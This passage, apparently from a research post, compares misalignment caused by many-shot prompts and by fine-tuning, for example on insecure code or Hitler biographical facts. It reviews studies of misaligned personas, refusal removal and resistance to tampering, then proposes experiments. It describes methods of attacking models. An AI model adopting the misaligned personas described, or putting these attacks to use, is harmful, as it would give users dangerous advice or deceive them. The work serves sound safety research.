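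With about six facts in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time. Within five to ten facts, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. GPT-4.1 also took on the identity, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80, even with more facts. The size of the drop again depended on the questions, and on a broader set of 38, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74.

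The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of these facts. The model identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% after five. Adding ordinary assistant answers to the prompt, as evidence against the persona, restored 68% of the lost alignment after two passes but only 14% after five. In log odds, 71% is 0.9 and 99% is 4.6, so under the belief-updating equation, the model should need much more opposing evidence after five passes.

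At the earlier stages of training, four or eight ordinary answers made the model more likely to identify as Hitler, which doesn't fit that equation. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and brought out the persona before the content of the answers could counteract it.

On three other datasets, which covered German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, prompting with up to 90 examples produced essentially no change of persona. Fine-tuning on these datasets does produce broader changes. For example, a model trained on archaic bird names starts giving nineteenth-century answers. The prompt failures therefore can't simply mean that the model has no broader persona to adopt.

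Berczi and colleagues think prompting works only when the examples suggest a coherent persona that was well represented in pre-training, and that lists of cities, dishes or birds are less likely to do so. These lists may also be weaker evidence of a persona, because a set of biographical facts can identify one person, while an old bird name might come from an old book or a user's preference for old names.

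The belief-updating equation shows roughly how much weaker the bird names would have to be as evidence. If evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, six biographical facts supply about 2.4 times as much evidence as one, and 90 bird names supply about 9.5 times as much as one. If both personas also start with the same prior probability, 90 bird names would fall short of even odds only if each counted for less than about a quarter as much as a biographical fact. Fine-tuning might overcome this weakness by giving each example more weight.

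But the failures might also occur because models generalize differently from a prompt than from training. In a prompt, the model may treat old bird names as a rule for naming birds only, while training on them changes weights that it also uses for other subjects. The results so far fit both explanations. If prompting and training differ only in strength, bird names should also need more training than biographical facts before the persona appears.

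### Role-play in prompts and in training

A commenter who tried to reproduce the prompt experiment found that Llama often described the person in the examples instead of speaking as him. Its answers included remarks that the questions seemed to build up a profile, which made the commenter suspect role-play rather than a real change of persona. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too and that personas from prompts are "largely role-play". They still regard role-play as a way of adopting a persona, and said early experiments suggested a deeper change after fine-tuning.

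Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such a change in models' activations. They trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They tested statements that are false today but that a historical figure would have believed. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised these statements' scores by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the same model, the scores of false statements that denied atrocities or endorsed the people responsible rose by 0.28. When challenged, the model trained to answer in character defended its false claims 14% of the time, and the misaligned model did so 56% of the time.

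System prompts and biographical facts in the prompt also had little effect on what the model represented as true. Ordinary fine-tuning on a persona was shallow too, so the difference between shallow and deep change doesn't match the difference between prompting and fine-tuning. But the comparison with emergent misalignment used different training data and statements. The models fine-tuned on a persona also had a system prompt describing it during the tests, so the results don't isolate the effect of the weights.

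Harmful advice is just as dangerous to a user when the model is role-playing. Whether the model is role-playing may matter more for predicting if the behaviour will last once the examples are gone.

### How the stopping point can create or erase a gap

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models (4 to 671 billion weights) on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They asked the models to complete 240 sentences on subjects such as deception and power. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard in both training runs, and three others met it in one.

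The researchers also tested the models at intervals during training. The table shows the last point at which the two consistently affected models had no significant misalignment, and how much of the insecure-coding task they had learned by then.

| Model and run | Last point without significant misalignment, out of 40 steps | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
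| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |

Suppose someone compares the first DeepSeek run with a prompt that leaves the model well behaved. At step 8, fine-tuning and prompting seem equally harmless. By the end of training, the insecure-code model scores 3.06 points below the secure-code model on a ten-point scale, and fine-tuning seems far more dangerous. If the prompt had caused mild misalignment, prompting would look worse than fine-tuning at step 8 but better by the end.

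A model that shows no misalignment at step 8 may still have changed. With hostile system prompts, 43% to 48% of the early-stopped Qwen model's answers were misaligned, compared with 52% to 53% after full training and 21% to 27% after training on secure code. The persona account predicts this result when fine-tuning stops just short of changing the default persona. By contrast, when the system prompt told the early-stopped DeepSeek model to be evil, 45% of its answers were misaligned, which is much closer to the 36% after training on secure code than to the 74% after full training.

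The low number of affected models partly reflects their size and the type of data. Both consistently affected models have more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reported lower alignment after fine-tuning on insecure code in all four models it tested, including two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models early in training, on average after 39% of the total fall in training loss. Their test included questions about harm and safety, which are closer to medical advice than to code. If a prompt of insecure code has no effect on a small model, this may be weak evidence about prompting, because fine-tuning on the same code might not affect the model either.

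How long training runs can also change how well a defence seems to work. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that stops fine-tuning from strengthening certain internal features. The method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the intended task, but the misalignment returned when training continued for long enough.

### Does misalignment really come after the task?

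Other results don't fit the idea that misalignment comes from training a model after it has already learned its task. Extra passes through the data should then increase misalignment, but Betley and colleagues found that they didn't. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried several learning-rate schedules for training on risky financial advice, and none produced a meaningfully better aligned model at the same or lower training loss.

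Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and the length of training, among other settings. For each pair of subjects, the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject, p, and the rate in the other subject, q, roughly followed

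Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, for example, and 84% becomes about 1. The intercept α and slope β were similar across most of the models. Training for less time usually moved a model down the same line, so it gave fewer unsafe answers elsewhere mainly because it had learned less of the unsafe behaviour in the first place.

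The two findings may be compatible. With α = −2.5 and β = 0.6, raising the unsafe rate in the training subject from 93% to 99.9% raises the rate elsewhere from 5% to 26%. Most of the misalignment elsewhere would therefore appear after the training task already looked almost learned, even though the two rates followed the same line throughout. This is only a possible explanation, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress on the task differently and used code.

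### More exposure or a different kind of generalization

The same line can help separate how much a model has learned from how far that learning spreads to other subjects. If a prompt and a training run produce points on one line, a stronger prompt or a shorter training run should bring the points together. If the prompt and the training run produce the same rate in the original subject but different rates elsewhere, they generalize differently.

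Such differences can occur within fine-tuning too. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three of a model's layers at a time. When they trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope relating unsafe behaviour in the second subject to unsafe behaviour in the first was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Among models that had learned the unsafe behaviour well and showed it at the same rate in the original subject, those trained in later layers showed less of it in the new subject. For sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), the choice of layers made little difference.

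On this basis, the celebrity test shows a difference in kind. Fine-tuning taught the model to produce the wrong names, and there is little reason to think that more training on the same sentences would have corrected this. The Hitler experiments look more like a difference in strength, at least in the models' answers, because both methods produced the persona and changed answers to unrelated questions. The question is still open for insecure code and bird names, because prompting might produce the broader change with many more examples or might never produce it.

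If prompts are only weaker than fine-tuning, models may become easier to misalign by prompting as they accept longer prompts. But if models generalize differently from prompts than from fine-tuning, even very long prompts may fail to reveal some of the misbehaviour that fine-tuning would cause.

Two methods could produce the same rate of misalignment but generalize differently. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. A prompted model and a fine-tuned one could likewise have the same overall rate, with one mostly giving reckless advice and the other mostly deceiving its users.

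## Experiments that could separate the explanations

The four explanations often predict the same result, so only experiments for which their predictions differ can separate them. The table shows how each explanation predicts five kinds of training will affect resistance to the same bad examples, both in the prompt and in fine-tuning data. An asterisk marks a prediction that needs an added assumption.

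| Training added | Implicit gradient descent (strong version) | Persona | First words | Attack coverage | Where predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety training, without attacks | Both rise or neither does | Both rise* | Both rise slightly | Neither rises* | All but attack coverage |
| Training on many-shot prompts | Both rise or neither does | Only prompt resistance rises* | Only prompt resistance rises* | Only prompt resistance rises | All but implicit gradient descent |
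| Deeper refusal training | Both rise or neither does | Both rise* | Both rise, weight resistance by less | Neither rises* | All but attack coverage |
| Persona training | Both rise or neither does | Both rise | Neither rises* | Neither rises* | First words and attack coverage |
| Training against weight changes | Both rise or neither does | Both rise* | Both rise* | Weight resistance rises, and perhaps prompt resistance* | All four, if prompt resistance rises too |

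Implicit gradient descent predicts only that resistance to misalignment by prompting and by fine-tuning will go together. It doesn't predict whether a given training method will work, so it is compatible with most of the table.

The persona predictions depend on two assumptions. The first is that training on many-shot prompts teaches the model to discount bad examples. The second is that general safety training, deeper refusal training and training against weight changes make the bad persona less likely from the start.

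The first-words account depends on the assumptions that bad examples work by changing how a response opens, that persona training leaves refusals as shallow as before, and that training against weight changes protects the opening. The coverage predictions depend on the assumption that training protects only against the kinds of attack it used, except that training against weight changes also protects against prompt attacks.

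No single experiment in the table separates all four explanations. Training on many-shot prompts separates implicit gradient descent from the other three. Persona training separates the persona account from the first-words and coverage accounts, and deeper refusal training separates those two from each other.

### One base model and several kinds of training

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of its conditions, could cover the whole table. Researchers would make seven versions of one base model. Five would each receive one kind of training from the table, one would receive the same amount of training on neutral text, and one would receive no further training. Comparing the last two would show how much resistance comes from extra training of any kind. They would then give every version the same bad examples, either in its prompt or by fine-tuning, starting with one example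 and repeatedly doubling the number. Fine-tuning would use each example once, so 64 examples would mean 64 different ones with either method.

Suitable data already exist. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used 24 datasets covering three subjects and four tasks, each in an aligned and a misaligned version. The two versions have the same questions and the same training and test split, and differ only in their answers. Each has 4,100 training examples, enough for 12 doublings from a single example. Running the aligned version at every dose would show how much of an effect comes from the format and number of the examples and how much from their bad content.

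Other studies have used parts of this design on harmless tasks. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and a combination of the two on sets of 3 to about 150 examples. With as few as 10 to 100 examples, fine-tuning often did better than prompting. The combination did at least as well as the better of the two. Lampinen and colleagues plotted the number of in-context examples and the number of training examples on the same axis in their test of an invented mathematical procedure. Neither study compared models before and after safety training.

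Researchers have tested persona-trained models against adversarial prompts and harmful fine-tuning in separate studies. *Open Character Training* (2025) gave models 11 personas by several methods and used a classifier to check whether their answers stayed in character under eight kinds of adversarial prompt. Personas from character training were more robust than personas from system prompts. *Context Awareness* tested character-trained models with harmful fine-tuning. Staying in character and avoiding harmful answers are different outcomes, so the two results can't be combined to measure the gap between resistance to prompting and resistance to fine-tuning.

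Another way to vary the dose is to keep the total number of examples fixed and change the share that are bad. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that broad misalignment depends on this share. Keeping the total fixed holds prompt length and the number of training steps constant, but the remaining good examples may strengthen refusals in a prompt and weaken them in training. Varying the total is therefore the better main design, with a few fixed-size runs as a check.

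The amount of fine-tuning is manageable for a small model. Testing seven versions, each trained with three random seeds, at 13 doses with three different sets of examples would take 819 harmful fine-tuning runs. Hossain and colleagues ran several thousand in their comparison of 21 models.

### Measuring the gap in doublings

Shots and training examples are different units, but researchers can count how many times each has to double. Let S₀ and S₁ be the number of shots needed to reach a fixed rate of misalignment before and after a safety training, and T₀ and T₁ the number of training examples needed. Then

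gap = log₂(S₁/S₀) − log₂(T₁/T₀)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety training raises the number of shots from 16 to 128 and the number of training examples from 100 to 200. The number of shots doubles three times and the number of training examples doubles once, so the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. If one shot always had the same effect as ten training examples, that factor of ten would appear in both T₀ and T₁ and cancel out.

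A gap above zero doesn't by itself show that training affected prompts and weights through different mechanisms. In Bigelow and colleagues' belief-updating equation, b is the log prior odds of the bad persona, γ the strength of the evidence from the shots, and α the rate at which later shots lose force. If each training example adds the same amount to the log odds, the equation gives, at even odds,

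doublings in shots = [log₂(b₁/b₀) − log₂(γ₁/γ₀)] / (1 − α)

doublings in training examples = log₂(b₁/b₀)

In the earlier example with α = 0.5, moving b from −8 to −16 gives a gap of 2 − 1 = 1, even though only the prior has changed. Halving γ instead gives a gap of 2 − 0 = 2. Researchers could estimate b, γ and α from the prompt results alone and publish the gap they expect before running the fine-tuning.

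The gap can also depend on the chosen rate of misalignment. In the same example, the change in b gives a gap of 1 at a rate of 50% but 1.14 at 20%. Reporting the gap at several rates would show whether a conclusion depends on this choice.

Each gap combines four estimated doses. If each dose has an independent standard error of a quarter of a doubling, the gap has a standard error of half a doubling. An experiment with that precision could detect a gap of 2 doublings but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 1 from a gap of 0.5.

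### Does the same example do the same work?

If in-context learning works like gradient descent, the examples and orderings that do the most harm in a prompt should also do the most harm in training. Researchers could put the same 32 bad examples in 20 different orders, test each order both in a prompt and in fine-tuning on one example at a time, and check whether the harm from each order correlates across the two methods. Shen and colleagues compared how much order matters for each method, whereas this correlation would show whether the same orders matter, even if one method is more sensitive overall.

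Experiments should test the choice of examples in the same way. In *Order Matters*, the choice of examples affected results 46% more than their order did on open-ended tasks, and 9% more on classification tasks. Harmful advice is open-ended, so comparing different sets of examples may reveal more than reordering one set.

Comparing the outputs or activations of the prompted and fine-tuned models is less informative. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* prompted a small Qwen model with 16 examples and separately trained it on the same examples by several methods. The fine-tuned models agreed with the prompted model on 81% to 83% of questions, but mostly because both were right. When the prompted model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only 13% to 18% of the time. Fine-tuning also shifted final-layer activations in a similar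 direction to prompting, with cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.82. But weight edits written by other AI models, without gradient descent, produced similar figures, so the resemblance may only mean that the models learned the same task.

We could learn more from which questions a model answers badly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues tested four models in three ways and measured how badly they answered questions that were more or less closely related to the insecure code used for fine-tuning.

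| Source of misbehaviour | Average harm score, out of 100 | Average correlation between distance and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| System prompt telling the model to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues reject a persona explanation because only the fine-tuned models consistently did worse on questions closer to the code. But the prompted models never saw the code. The eight examples in their prompts answered general questions, so there was little reason for their behaviour to depend on how close a question was to the code. A fairer test would use the same examples in the prompt and in training, match the overall rate of misalignment, and compare the results question by question. Close agreement would support either implicit gradient descent or a shared persona, and disagreement would count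 against both.

### The same text with a different meaning

The persona account predicts that the same text should have more effect as an assistant's reply than as a document, both in training and in a prompt. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for prompts. A training version would have to calculate the loss on the same words in both formats. Otherwise, the documents might have less effect only because the model trained on different tokens. The coverage account makes no prediction about format, and implicit gradient descent predicts only that format should matter by a similar number of doublings for prompts and for training.

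A stricter test keeps the text and format the same and changes only the reason for the bad answer. For example, the user might ask for insecure code to use in a security class. Nadaf used this method to measure the effect of the first training step. In 69% of 75 groups of test questions, the same code pushed the model further towards broadly misaligned answers when the user had not asked for insecure code than when they had. This fits the persona account, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect common to both versions, and ordinary chat data pushed the model harder than the insecure code did. Putting the same two versions in a prompt, in amounts chosen in advance, would show whether the stated reason matters there too.

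### Where in the answer the change occurs

To test the first-words account, researchers could measure how much fine-tuning and many-shot prompting each change the model's probabilities at every token in a fixed set of bad answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues did this for fine-tuning and found the largest changes at the start. If many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with bad examples, spreads its effect across the whole answer, the account would explain fine-tuning better than it explains prompting.

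A causal version of the test would start both the prompted and the fine-tuned model's answers with the first few words of a safe answer. If the answers then stay safe, the attack depended on the opening. If both models return to bad advice, protecting the opening can't be enough. This test also works for emergent misalignment, where there may be no refusal to protect.

### Blocking a persona in prompts and in training

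Blocking persona directions during fine-tuning can prevent emergent misalignment. A matching experiment would block the same directions while the model reads bad examples in a prompt. If the persona account is right, blocking these directions should reduce misalignment much more than blocking random ones, both in fine-tuning and in prompting.

Removing different directions can reverse the result. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice and then removed its own misalignment direction, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed a direction found in a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. Researchers should therefore take the directions from the original model before either attack, as Nadaf did. The random directions used for comparison should also carry a similar share of the model's activity. Nadaf matched the number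 of directions but not this share, so removing the persona directions may have disturbed the model more than removing the random ones.

### Weight changes inside and outside the trained set

Testing the coverage account requires attacks that were not used to train the defence. Researchers could train one version of a model to resist low-rank fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and another to resist edits that remove its refusal direction. They would then attack both versions with both methods, and with full fine-tuning on other subjects. If coverage determines resistance, each version's resistance should increase most against the attack it was trained to resist. If training instead makes bad behaviour less likely in general, resistance should increase by similar amounts across attacks.

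The people who build the defences shouldn't choose the outside attacks. Che and colleagues separated these roles in one part of their study, where only team members linked to the UK AI Security Institute knew the details of the institute's private attack.

### Controls for coherence and for floor and ceiling effects

A strong attack can make a model incoherent, which lowers the measured rate of misalignment if incoherent answers count as harmless. In Nadaf's steering experiment, the rate fell at very high doses because few answers made sense, although 87% of the coherent answers at one high dose were misaligned. Liu and colleagues reported their results with and without a coherence filter. In their finance test, the gap between demonstrations and documents was 30.0 points with the filter and 34.4 without it. The factorial experiment should also report both sets of results, and exclude doses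 at which few answers are coherent.

A floor effect hides differences between models that almost never misbehave. Nadaf's fine-tuned models gave too few misaligned answers to distinguish training on insecure code from training on the same code with an educational purpose. His main measure was therefore the average log-probability of prepared misaligned answers minus that of matched aligned answers. For example, if the averages were −40 for misaligned answers and −25 for aligned ones, the difference would be −15. An attack that raised the misaligned average to −30 would change the difference to −5, even if sampled answers still looked safe. Researchers should report both averages as well as the difference, because in one of Nadaf's experiments every fine-tuning run made the aligned answers more probable too.

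*Conditional misalignment* found that some misalignment appears only when the prompt contains a cue, so standard questions can miss it. Each fine-tuned version therefore needs a second test with prompts that resemble its training data.

Results can hit a ceiling if the smallest dose is too large. Che and colleagues found that a single training step raised hazardous-knowledge scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of eight unlearning methods. Starting with one example helps avoid this. If a model never reaches the set rate within its context limit, the result is a lower bound. For example, if the number of shots needed rises from 16 to more than 256 while the number of training examples needed doubles, the gap is more than 3 doublings.

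### Judge error, seeds and equal capability

Errors by an AI judge partly cancel when they are the same before and after safety training. They don't cancel if training changes the style of the answers and so the judge's accuracy. On a sample of 320 answers, Liu and colleagues' judge caught 85.1% of those that people labelled misaligned and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the rest. A standard correction is

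true rate = (judged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For finance demonstrations, this correction raises the judged rate from 27.5% to 31.4%, very close to the human figure of 31.3%. For sports, it raises the rate from 26.3% to 30.0%, although the uncorrected rate already matched the human figure. The same correction doesn't work for every condition, so people need to check a sample from each. The experiments should also use the same judge throughout, as *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* did in its paired comparisons.

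Random variation comes from several sources. In their test of the mathematical procedure, Lampinen and colleagues averaged over 3,000 prompts at each dose but used only three fine-tuning datasets, which made the fine-tuning results much less certain. Harm scores also vary with wording. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to standard questions, average scores for the same question spread over 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. The experiment therefore needs many questions and several sets of examples, and it should repeat the safety training with different seeds so that a lucky run isn't mistaken for a successful method.

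A model may also seem resistant because it has become less capable. Che and colleagues accounted for this in their unlearning study by scoring each method. They subtracted any loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous knowledge, then divided the result by the largest possible loss of hazardous knowledge. Representation rerouting scored 0.96 out of 1, while TAR, the method most resistant to fine-tuning, scored 0.09.

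For safety training, a more direct control is to teach every version of the model a harmless task, both by prompting and by fine-tuning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after many-shot training a model needs eight times as many bad examples in its prompt before it misbehaves, but also four times as many harmless examples to learn the harmless task. The fourfold increase would reflect a general loss of in-context learning, and only the remaining factor of two would be specific to misbehaviour.

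### How mixed mechanisms would appear

More than one explanation may be right, and combining two kinds of training could help show this. In the belief-updating example, either doubling b or halving γ would double the required shots twice, from 64 to 256. Doing both would double them four times, to 1,024, because the changes act on different parts of the equation. But if two kinds of training each lower b by 8, together they move it from −8 to −24, and the required shots rise only to 576, or about 3.2 doublings. If combining two methods produces fewer doublings than the sum of their separate effects, that would suggest they work partly through the same mechanism.

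Tests of single explanations can also give partial results. If blocking the persona directions removes half of the misalignment and a safe opening removes most of the rest, both mechanisms probably contribute. Fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to play characters in general, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes. Researchers could check this by asking equally misaligned prompted and fine-tuned models to play other characters. If only the fine-tuned models played them poorly, this damage would be part of the difference between prompting and fine-tuning.

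### Results that would refute each explanation

| Explanation | Result that would count decisively against it |
|---|---|
| Implicit gradient descent (strong version) | Two versions need the same number of shots but clearly different numbers of training examples |
| Persona | Blocking persona directions reduces broad misalignment no more than blocking matched random directions, in prompts and in training |
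| First words | Both attacks work just as well after a safe opening, and deeper refusal training raises neither resistance |
| Attack coverage | Protection is as strong against unfamiliar attacks as against those used in training |

Each result would have to hold across random seeds and sets of examples. Even then, it would refute an explanation only for the kind of model and misbehaviour tested, and a weaker version of the explanation could still be true. For the persona result, researchers would also need to check that they had found the right directions, for example by showing that adding them to the original model produces the bad character.
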